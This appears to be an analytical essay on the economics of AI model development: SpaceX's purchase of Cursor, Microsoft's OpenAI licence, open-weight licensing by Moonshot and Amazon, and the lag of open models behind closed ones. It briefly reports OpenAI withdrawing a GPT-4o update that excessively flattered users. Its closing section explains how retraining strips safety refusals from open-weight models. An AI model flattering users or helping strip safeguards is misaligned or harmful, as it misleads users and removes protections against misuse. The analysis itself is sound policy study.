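This is nearly the reverse of an ordinary rental, such as Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $3,850 per chip. Cursor also used SpaceX's chips, but SpaceX would have had to pay Cursor if the companies had parted ways. At Anthropic's rate, $8.5 billion would rent all 325,000 chips for nearly seven months.

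The size of the fee suggests that SpaceX valued Cursor's data and engineers very highly. The fee probably also compensated Cursor for the risk of being left without a buyer. Cursor had been negotiating to raise $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, and SiliconANGLE notes that Cursor reportedly dropped those plans because of the deal.

SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor on 16 June, days after its shares began trading, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). By then the companies had been "jointly training a model" for a few months, according to SpaceX, as quoted by Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that they released Grok 4.5 on 8 July and that the acquisition closed on 14 August. SpaceX paid entirely in shares. At the price on the day of closing, $60 billion was about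 440 million shares, or roughly 3% of the company.

### What each company brought to Grok 4.5

SpaceX supplied the chips and trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300s, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. At the rate Anthropic pays, even 20,000 chips would cost about $77 million a month. The true cost may differ, since Anthropic's price also covers storage and networking and may apply to a different mix of chips. For comparison, $77 million would pay for about 170 training runs like the last one for Thomson Reuters' legal model.

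Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, told customers that the company had trained a model from scratch on Colossus, according to The Next Web's *SpaceXAI and Cursor could ship their first joint AI model*. He apparently meant Grok 4.5, which would be the first Cursor model that did not start from another developer's weights.

Cursor brought data that few companies have. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that training included trillions of tokens recording how people and agents work with codebases and software tools. Public code repositories mostly contain finished work and leave out much of what an agent needs to learn, such as what a programmer asked for, which file the agent opened next, why a test failed and how someone corrected the mistake. SpaceX's prospectus gives similar reasons for wanting the data and adds that programmers provide quick feedback and that software can often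 check their results.

Most of these records come from people or other models, so they are off-policy for Grok and better suited to next-token training than reinforcement learning.

Cursor built new tasks for the reinforcement-learning stage, many of them too hard for the best existing models to solve. An engineer describes a problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of agents then build, test and refine the training environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

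The model needs harder tasks because it learns from a group of attempts only when some succeed and others fail. If it solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both results is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the chance of seeing both successes and failures is 99% when the model solves the task half the time, but only 8% when it solves the task 99% of the time. As a model improves, more of its old practice tasks waste computing power. Tasks it never solves are just as useless, so new ones have to be difficult but solvable.

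Grok 4.5 is also less specialised than Composer, because Cursor added research papers, scientific problems and other office work to the training data. Cursor still offers the cheaper Composer 2.5 alongside the joint model, and plans more models of Composer 2.5's size.

### How good the joint models are

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI said at launch that Grok 4.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, but did not claim that it outperformed the largest and newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Grok 4.5's main attraction was its price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8.

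Handy AI's *Model Drop* also cites Grok as needing 4.2 times fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs. Combined with the lower price, that would make Grok's output about 17 times cheaper on this test. But SpaceX may be selling Grok for less than it costs to run, since its AI business made an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025.

Cursor did not report a score for Grok 4.5 on its own benchmark, CursorBench, because an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data and given the model an unfair advantage of unknown size. Keeping a benchmark's tasks private stops other developers from training on them, but a company that pre-trains on its own data also has to keep its tests strictly separate from that data.

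The companies released Grok 4.6 in August and later trained Grok 4.7 on a new, larger base model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives these scores:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0, software engineering | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, long command-line tasks | 37.6% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
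| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional, clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 is close to GPT-5.6 Sol on the coding tests but well behind Fable 5.1 on long command-line tasks. It scored better than Grok 4.6 on every test, but Cursor ran the new model at a higher reasoning setting on most of them, so some of the gain may come from longer thinking. Cursor also changed the reinforcement learning between the two versions, so it is impossible to tell how much the larger base contributed.

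The legal result is the most surprising. Grok 4.7's score is almost the same as the 19.7% that Harvey reported for Tenet, its specialised legal model. The two companies may have used different versions of the test or different harnesses, but if the scores are comparable, a general model caught up with Harvey's specialised one within months.

On GDPval, a test of professional work, Grok 4.7 has an Elo rating of 1,695 and Fable 5.1 has 1,735. Elo ratings turn comparisons between pairs of answers into a single scale. The expected share of wins for model A against model B is:

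1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

By this formula, evaluators would prefer Grok 4.7's work to Fable 5.1's about 44% of the time, and to Grok 4.6's about 63% of the time.

These scores show that SpaceX and Cursor can build a competitive model, but not that Cursor needed to pre-train one. The best test would be to apply the same data and reinforcement learning to a strong open model such as Kimi K3 and compare the results, but neither company has published such a comparison.

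### Who holds the weights and the user data

The two arrangements differ most in what a partner has to give up:

| | Nemotron Coalition | SpaceX and Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the computing power | Nvidia | SpaceX |
| Cursor's contribution | Evaluation datasets and requirements | Trillions of tokens of usage data, engineers and practice tasks |
| Gets the weights | Anyone, once Nvidia releases them | SpaceX, which now owns Cursor |
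| Gets the benefit of Cursor's data | Cursor and its competitors | SpaceX and Cursor |
| Cost to Cursor's independence | None that is known | Cursor became part of SpaceX |
| Available by early December 2026 | No Nemotron 4 model | Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 |

Customers use the Grok models through Cursor, Grok Build (SpaceXAI's own coding tool), or an API, and cannot download the weights. Between the release of Grok 4.5 and the closing of the acquisition, SpaceX and Cursor were separate companies that both had a stake in the model, and Cursor did not say in its launch announcement which of them owned it. SpaceX's prospectus is more explicit about Anthropic, which keeps the rights to any models and data it puts on SpaceX's machines. Two companies that train a model together need to settle ownership in advance, because they cannot divide the weights if they separate.

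Since acquiring Cursor, SpaceX has owned both the company that collects the data and the models trained on it. SpaceX said in its prospectus it expected access to developers' prompts, revisions and design decisions to improve Grok. Programmers' work in Cursor can therefore help improve a general model that SpaceX also sells to banks and law firms.

Cursor also depends on its new owner for chips. The Next Web quotes Cursor as expecting access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". But SpaceX rents many of those chips to Anthropic and Google, and Axios points out that SpaceX may have to choose between renting them out and using them for its own models. Every 10,000 chips that Cursor uses for training could instead earn SpaceX about $38 million a month at Anthropic's rate.

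### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Companies can also share weights privately without training a model together or merging. Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI since 2019, has a long-standing contractual right to use OpenAI's models. The early terms excluded any system that OpenAI's board judged to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could therefore have withheld its most valuable model from Microsoft.

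The two companies removed that risk in October 2025. Under the revised terms, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reaches AGI before then. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030 or when an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. The same limit applies to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights of OpenAI's commercial models, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them, until 2032.

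Another revision, in April 2026, let OpenAI offer its models outside Microsoft's cloud, which developers had needed for most OpenAI services. OpenAI immediately began selling them through Amazon. In return for the change, OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*. Microsoft still has the models, but customers have less reason to buy them from Microsoft.

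Microsoft has used its rights to OpenAI's models to run them in its own cloud, build them into its products, and let customers fine-tune them on a schedule Microsoft sets. An ordinary API customer could do none of this. Even with a licence to excellent weights, Microsoft evidently still wanted to control a base model, since it has also trained its own MAI models, which it can change and license without consulting OpenAI.

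### Why tuning open weights was not enough for Cursor

Composer 2.5 performed almost as well as the best closed models inside Cursor's editor, at a fraction of the price. Pre-training a new base therefore needs some explanation. Part of it is that a free base model saved Cursor only a small share of its computing. If the base accounted for about 15% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, as one estimate suggests, a new base of the same size would have added only about 18% to what Cursor was already spending:

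0.15 / 0.85 = 0.18

This leaves out failed experiments, data preparation and the engineers' time, which a developer new to pre-training would need a lot of. Even so, the calculation is very different for Thomson Reuters. Its last training run cost less than $450,000 in chip time, and a base model would have cost many times its whole training budget.

Cursor also had an unusually large amount of data. For 2 trillion tokens of it to make up a quarter of the mix in continued pre-training, Cursor would need another 6 trillion tokens of general text. Training a model with 32 billion active weights, like Kimi K2.5, on all 8 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, more than half of what Moonshot used to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5. At this scale, continued pre-training takes so much compute that training a new model from scratch, with full control over its design, becomes a reasonable alternative.

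Cursor also faced strong commercial pressure. Coding was moving from editors that assist a programmer to agents that complete whole tasks in a terminal. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* reports that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model the priority. Open weights had already made Cursor less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, but it still had to wait for Moonshot or another developer to publish a better base model.

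Cursor could have stayed independent and pre-trained a model on rented chips, as many AI companies do. The merger gave it far more computing power than it could probably have afforded. It also solved a problem for SpaceX, whose Grok models had few business users.

### Choices that later tuning inherits

A downstream developer with the weights can change almost any behaviour of a model to some extent, but some properties are very expensive to change after pre-training.

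The data mix is the most flexible of these, because continued pre-training can add specialist text later. But a developer without the original data can only approximate the old mix. A pre-training partner can include its data from the start and choose the proportions by experiment. It can also ask for material to be left out, which is much easier than removing its influence from a finished model.

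The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is harder to replace. A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary of 160,000 tokens with 7,000 numbers each requires 1.12 billion weights, and the rest of the network has been trained to work with those tokens. Developers can add tokens later, but the model needs substantial further training to use them well.

This matters especially for languages that were rare in the tokenizer's training text. If the tokenizer splits a Hindi sentence into 40 pieces where a better one would need 20, the model takes twice as many steps to write the sentence and can fit only half as much Hindi into its context. Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages, could gain more from influencing the choice of tokenizer than from any amount of post-training. The tokenizer also limits which models can serve as teachers in on-policy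 distillation.

A model's architecture largely determines how fast it runs and how much memory it needs. Cursor could add layers to K2.5 that predict several tokens ahead, but it could not easily change the number of experts or how the attention layers worked. Nvidia attributes the promised speed of Nemotron 4 to a new architecture, so developers who want that speed will have to move to the new model and repeat any tuning they have already done.

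Developers can shrink a model after training by removing parts of it or distilling it, usually with some loss of quality. Enlarging it is harder because the added weights are untrained. Developers who rely on published weights can choose only from the released sizes. Cursor can now train one model for cheap, fast coding and another for long, difficult work, and it moved to a larger base for Grok 4.7 when it wanted more capability.

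Post-training cannot change when a base model is released. A company that takes part in pre-training can prepare its reinforcement-learning tasks while the base model is still training and start using them the day training ends. This advantage depends on having some say over the schedule. SpaceX and Cursor released three joint models within months of their agreement, while most coalition members are waiting for a base model whose timing depends on Nvidia and Mistral.

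## Moonshot, Amazon and the supply of open weights

Cursor and Harvey built their models on weights that Moonshot had published, and Thomson Reuters used Alibaba's, so none of the three had to pay for pre-training. The developers that paid for it need some other way to recover the cost. Moonshot sells little besides models, so it has begun to charge companies that host them. Amazon sells computing power and can profit from a free model if customers run it on Amazon's machines.

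### Why Moonshot publishes weights

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. According to Interconnected, a technology blog, the model attracted so little interest that Moonshot decided to publish the weights of later models. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of the company until programmers found that its models were good at coding and cheap.

Publishing weights also helps Moonshot cope with a shortage of chips. It cannot serve everyone who wants its models, and it had to pause new sign-ups when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Other companies, called hosts, can run the models on their own servers and sell access. They also reach customers who would never send confidential data to a company in China. Moonshot loses some sales to the hosts, but it could not have made many of those sales itself.

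Moonshot earns most of its income by selling access to its models. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current income over a full year, passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after K2.5's release, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars to get priority on Moonshot's servers. People were evidently willing to pay Moonshot to run the model even though its weights were free. Still, this revenue is small compared with the more than $2 billion the company raised from investors in May.

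The public licence for K2.5, which was at issue in the dispute over Cursor's Composer 2, brought in no money at all.

### What changed with Kimi K3

The K3 licence is stricter. In the text that Willison reproduces, a company "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" if, together with its affiliates, it runs a "Model as a Service business" and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The K2 licence set its revenue threshold twelve times as high, at $20 million a month, and companies that passed it only had to display the model's name. Interconnected calls the K3 threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

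Large hosts need the agreement before they use K3 "for any commercial purpose", so the clause seems to cover even a host's own customer-support chatbot. It presumably doesn't cover a company like Harvey, which sells a finished product rather than access to a model. If so, Harvey could owe Moonshot nothing, however much it earned from its K3-based model.

Downstream developers may still pay indirectly, through their hosts. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 on their clouds, in line with what it had offered other large customers. At K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, that is up to $4.50 per million. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not settled how Moonshot would audit the number of tokens sold. Under revenue sharing, a supplier has to trust the host's count or win the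 right to check it, which isn't necessary when it simply makes the weights free to download.

When Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers already offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. This may be because hosts that owe Moonshot a share have less room to undercut it, but the weights were also new, so competition had not had time to lower prices.

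Moonshot also offered each new model only on its own platform for a short time before releasing the weights. K3 launched on 16 July, and Moonshot released its weights on 27 July. The next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October. Its weights followed on 4 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). During those 11 or 12 days Moonshot had no competition from hosts, but its shortage of chips limited how much it could sell. The delay may have been more useful for negotiating, since a host that wanted to offer the model from the first day had to reach an agreement before then.

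Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The two models share one pre-training run, so Moonshot can recover its cost from both. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). Moonshot's downstream customers get a better base model, but so do their rivals, and K3.1 Pro may already have some of the skills that these customers trained into K3.

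### Amazon's licence for Ergo

Amazon (2026) says it published Ergo's weights because customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Lambert adds that Amazon's chief executive told investors customers worry about depending on Chinese models.

Amazon also has a commercial motive. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs a server with several data-centre chips, so many customers will rent one. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) expects AWS to gain from customers who want Amazon to host the model. The fastest version, which Amazon says reaches 2,200 tokens per second, runs on Amazon's own Trainium3SR chips. In *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, Millward (2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on models and chips, said the company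 would also adapt other developers' models to those chips. Amazon can therefore sell more chip time even when customers prefer another developer's model.

Ergo's licence has almost the same threshold as K3's. According to AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026), a company with a "Model as a Service business" and more than $20 million in revenue in any 12 months "must enter into a separate written agreement with Amazon" before it offers Ergo or a customised version. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Amazon Ergo* that the figure covers the whole corporate group's revenue, not just its earnings from Ergo, so a large group that sells access to models as a sideline also needs a contract. Unlike K3's clause, Amazon's exempts companies that use the model in features of their own products.

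| Model | Condition in the licence |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months need an agreement with Moonshot; a display requirement remains |
| Ergo | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months need an agreement with Amazon; a use policy applies to everyone |
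| GLM-5.3 | A hosting condition applies only above $10 billion in revenue |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | No revenue test |

Amazon's definition of a model service includes fine-tuning, so a company above the threshold would need Amazon's agreement to offer Ergo through a training interface like Tinker. A developer that trains Ergo on its own machines for its own product needs no such agreement. The terms therefore favour companies that can manage the training themselves.

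The use policy applies whoever runs the model. According to Cornelißen, its main conditions are that users must not deliberately bypass the model's safeguards, and that decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law require human oversight, testing and notices to the people who use the system. Altered copies that bypass the safeguards are already on Hugging Face, the site where Amazon published the weights. Amazon also states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. These terms could matter to a company like Harvey, whose whole business is legal work. Amazon is unlikely to notice a breach on a customer's own servers, but a cautious legal department may want to comply anyway.

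Nvidia licenses Nemotron 3 Ultra under OpenMDW 1.1, which has no revenue threshold. Reflection AI, another member of the Nemotron Coalition, published the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October. Beam has about 500 billion weights and was trained for two months on several thousand chips. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the ready-made fine-tuning programs released with the model, and the tools for measuring how a developer's changes affect its abilities and safeguards. Such tools can save more work in post-training than a generous licence does.

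However, these models are weaker. In Amazon's table of results on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7%, Beam 42.0%, Ergo 74.2% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 77.9%. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is a middle option, with a score of 69.5% and a hosting condition that affects only very large companies.

Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock. Amazon sets this price and also decides which large hosts may compete with it. AI Founders reports that six outside providers offered Ergo within two days of its release, but most were small, and no large host has publicly said that it signed an agreement. If few large hosts sign, Ergo will be more like an ordinary Bedrock model that customers can also download. Lambert considers it a crucial question whether revenue sharing earns its suppliers enough to last, and the suppliers have published nothing that would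 answer it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer who builds on open weights starts with a weaker model than the best closed ones. Analysts often express the gap in months. Lambert takes the open model's score on an index and finds when closed models first reached it. If a closed model first scored 46 in June and an open model scores 46 in November, the open model is five months behind.

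According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model on 1 September was five points below the best closed one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch puts the average gap at eight points, or about four months. At that rate, closed models gain about two points a month, so the September gap was about two and a half months. Mozilla notes that the gap narrows when a strong open model comes out and widens again with the next closed one, so any estimate depends partly on when it is made.

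A second estimate uses data from METR, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag means that closed models manage tasks this many times as long:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

For open models, the task length doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would need only about 3.1 months to reach the current level of closed models, although closed models were at the current level of open models 4.4 months ago.

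Mozilla does not separate its figures by country, but they mostly describe how far Chinese open models lag, because the open model it compares with the closed leaders is usually K3. American open models are further behind. AI Founders reports scores of 47 for K3.1 Pro and 38 for Ergo on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index. Lambert, speaking from memory, put K3.1 Pro in the low 40s. He also put Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, the leading American open model before Ergo, at about the level of GLM 5.3, in the low 30s. The American models have therefore gained ground quickly but have not caught up. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index at its launch.

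In September, the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on version 4.1.1 of the same index. That gap can't be applied to version 5 because the two versions use different scales.

Amazon's table compares the best Chinese and American open models with two generations of closed ones:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Best of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 |
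|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work | 63.3 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 9.0 | 70.2 |
| ProgramBench, rebuilding whole programs | 24.1 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 68.8 |
| Amazon's private software test | 58.6 | 65.4 | 55.3 | 85.3 |

On DeepSWE, K3.1 Pro has no lag. On ProgramBench, both open models are barely ahead of the older closed generation, and the newer closed generation scores almost three times as high. An index that gives more weight to tests like DeepSWE will therefore show a much shorter lag.

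Tests that models have nearly solved also hide differences between them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On GDPval, which covers professional work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, so evaluators would prefer Claude Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

Results also depend on who runs the test. Moonshot reports 31.5 for K3.1 Pro on ProgramBench, whereas Amazon measured 24.1. Ergo scores higher than K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private test but lower on the public index. Amazon kept the private test's tasks out of Ergo's training, but they come from Amazon's own businesses and may resemble other work it used to develop the model.

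A four-month lag does not necessarily rule out an open-weight base model. Thomson Reuters estimated that its own training was worth up to seven months of progress in its field. A developer whose product depends on building large programs from scratch would have a much larger gap to close.

### Distillation from closed models

Open models might keep up with closed ones partly because their developers use distillation to learn from the closed models. One form of distillation, supervised fine-tuning on a closed model's answers, is cheap and needs only text access. For example, 100,000 solutions of 20,000 tokens each come to two billion output tokens, which would cost $50,000 at the price of Claude Opus 4.8.

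US officials have accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to help build K3, Outlook Business reports. Moonshot denied this and attributed K3's improvement to original changes in the model's architecture. Neither side gave a measurement of how much worse K3 would be without data from closed models.

Xie and colleagues' experiments on smaller models suggest that distillation could contribute a lot, although their teachers and students were often versions of the same model. On-policy distillation is a poor way to teach a model new facts, so a copied model would probably still need extensive pre-training of its own.

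K3.1 Pro's results do not show whether its developers used distillation. The model scored higher than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, which is hard to achieve by imitating them alone, but its developers could have started with distilled answers and improved on them with reinforcement learning. Its weak results on ProgramBench are consistent with either distillation of selected skills or reinforcement learning that concentrated on those skills.

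Developers also train on the output of open models, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling. Suppliers differ on whether they allow this. Databricks, which hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers from using the output to build competing models. Ergo's licence has no rule about this, according to Cornelißen.

Anthropic published *Distillation defenses* on 12 October 2026, and OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. In general, the owner of a closed model can make copying harder by returning less information, for example by withholding token probabilities or summarising the model's reasoning. It can also look for accounts that send unusually large and systematic sets of prompts. Returning less information also affects honest customers, such as those who want to use a closed model as the teacher in on-policy distillation. Detection avoids this problem, but a determined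 copier can spread its requests over many accounts.

If distillation explains much of the open models' progress, the gap should widen once these defences take effect. K3.1 Pro came out 11 days after Anthropic's announcement, too soon to show any effect. Later models will not isolate the defences' effect either, because a US rule restricting Chinese companies' access to chips took effect the day before OpenAI's announcement.

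### Will suppliers keep releasing weights?

Demand for open models is strong. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter by token volume were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that customers in health care, government and humanitarian work want to know what data went into a model. But popularity alone does not pay for pre-training. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones in Mozilla's survey.

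The essay *Open Weight Durability* argues that open models almost certainly do not pay for themselves at any company that releases them. It attributes the supply of open models to heavy investment in AI, the prestige of open work, light regulation and the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic hold. A company that is behind gives away little by publishing its weights. The essay predicts that a Chinese company that overtook Claude and GPT would probably stop releasing them. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a partial counterexample. The model was not ahead overall, but it already beat some leading closed models on several tests when Moonshot released its weights.

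An illustration with invented costs shows what a supplier like Moonshot would have to sell. Suppose a model costs $300 million to develop, including staff and failed experiments. The supplier keeps 40% of its own sales, R, after paying for the chips that serve customers. It also receives 30% of the hosts' sales, H. It breaks even when:

0.4 · R + 0.3 · H = $300 million

Without revenue sharing, the supplier has to sell $750 million itself. If hosts pay their share and sell twice as much as the supplier, the supplier has to sell $300 million and the hosts $600 million. To sell $300 million in six months, the supplier would have to average $50 million a month, about six times Moonshot's rate in March 2026. At K3.1 Pro's prices, with three input tokens for every output token, the combined $900 million amounts to 225 trillion tokens.

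In this example, the supplier earns almost as much from a dollar of a host's sales as from a dollar of its own, and the host's sales don't use the supplier's chips. That suits Moonshot, which is short of chips. The calculation also depends on how long the model sells. K3 was Moonshot's best model for only 14 weeks before K3.1 Pro replaced it, though sales of both models help pay for the same pre-training.

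A cloud company can instead recover the $300 million through extra sales. At a 30% profit margin, the model would have to bring in $1 billion. Only new business counts, since a customer who moves from Claude on Bedrock to the cheaper Ergo may reduce Amazon's revenue. Nvidia can similarly recover the cost of its Nemotron models through chip sales. *Open Weight Durability* describes chip companies as among the most promising long-term backers for this reason. It also gives a favorable view of Thinking Machines' approach of selling post-training, but says it is doubtful that anyone has yet shown it to be profitable.

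Amazon and Nvidia therefore have reasons to continue even if the models never make a profit. They need only a model good enough to bring in customers, not the best possible one. Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and the future supply of those models depends on decisions by the US and Chinese governments.

K3's licence has made Moonshot easier for the US government to reach, because a contract to share revenue is plainly a business transaction. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, argued that courts might treat a download of published weights as an exempt transfer of information. The Commerce Department can block transactions with foreign companies that it considers a security risk, and sanctions could also forbid them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American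 hosts might then have to drop K3, and companies that had tuned it would need to run the model themselves or switch to another base. They would still have the weights, but it is unclear whether they could lawfully keep using them.

Washington considered a ban and decided against it in the summer, according to Mozilla, but has since restricted access to computing power. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to train on Nvidia chips that they could not import. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Companies that build on its models would then have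 to use an older base model for longer. Moonshot would also have fewer chips to serve customers, which would make income from hosts more important.

China's government could also restrict the supply. It has required export licences for some AI techniques since 2020 and could decide that the strongest models are too valuable to publish. Companies that already have K3 or K3.1 Pro could keep training them, but for a newer base model they would have to rely on American suppliers, whose best open model is still nine points behind on Artificial Analysis's index.

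## Safeguards when downstream developers can retrain the model

Harvey could turn Kimi K3 into a legal model because training can change any behaviour that depends on the weights. That includes behaviour the original developer added for safety, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. A refusal is a string of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely, like any other string.

### How retraining weakens safety training

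Developers can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a model to find flaws in the company's own software. On one task, the model succeeds in three attempts and gets a reward of 1 each time. In the fourth, it refuses because the request looks like hacking, and gets 0. The average reward is 0.75, so the refusal has an advantage of −0.75 and training makes it less likely. The company wants this for its own code, but if the training contains no task where refusing was right, the model may also become more likely to comply with requests to attack other people's systems.

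Supervised fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards through forgetting. Developers do much of a model's safety training during post-training, and it often changes the model less than it seems to. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities. A little further training on a relevant task can restore the hidden capabilities.

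Developers can therefore deliberately remove safeguards at little cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences designed to withstand retraining. When outside teams tested them, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. Some of the experiments that removed safeguards did so through fine-tuning services for closed models, but the owner of a closed model can screen the training data or the tuned model, as OpenAI did.

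### What an owner can do before and after release

| | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | See requests, look for misuse, check who the customers are | See nothing on other people's machines |
| Filter | Block dangerous inputs and outputs with separate software | Supply the same software, which users can switch off |
| Correct | Change the model for every customer at once | Publish a better version, which users may ignore |
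| Withdraw | Close an account or stop serving the model | Stop distributing the files, while existing copies keep working |

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the previous version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month.

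The largest open models are so big that most people will use them through a hosting company. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. The host can filter requests and close accounts, much as OpenAI can. These controls protect against casual misuse, but not against a group that can afford to rent the machines itself.

A company that builds a product on open weights also gains most of the powers in the table's middle column. Cursor and Harvey decide which version of a model their customers get and can filter the model's output or replace the model. Moonshot has lost that control over their products, so Cursor and Harvey are now responsible for using it well.

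### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can do little after release, so it has to decide beforehand what the model should be able to do. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to "release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

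Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws, and Constantin reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is valuable because developers rarely publish such comparisons. Moonshot's cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.2-point gain over K3, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain came without the removed material, presumably from better coding, planning and tool use, since someone who can find and fix a bug in a large program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one.

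The cuts may also have come too late, because K3.1 Pro shares K3's pre-training and probably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking at that stage. The scores do not show how much retraining it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because only Moonshot has the uncut version.

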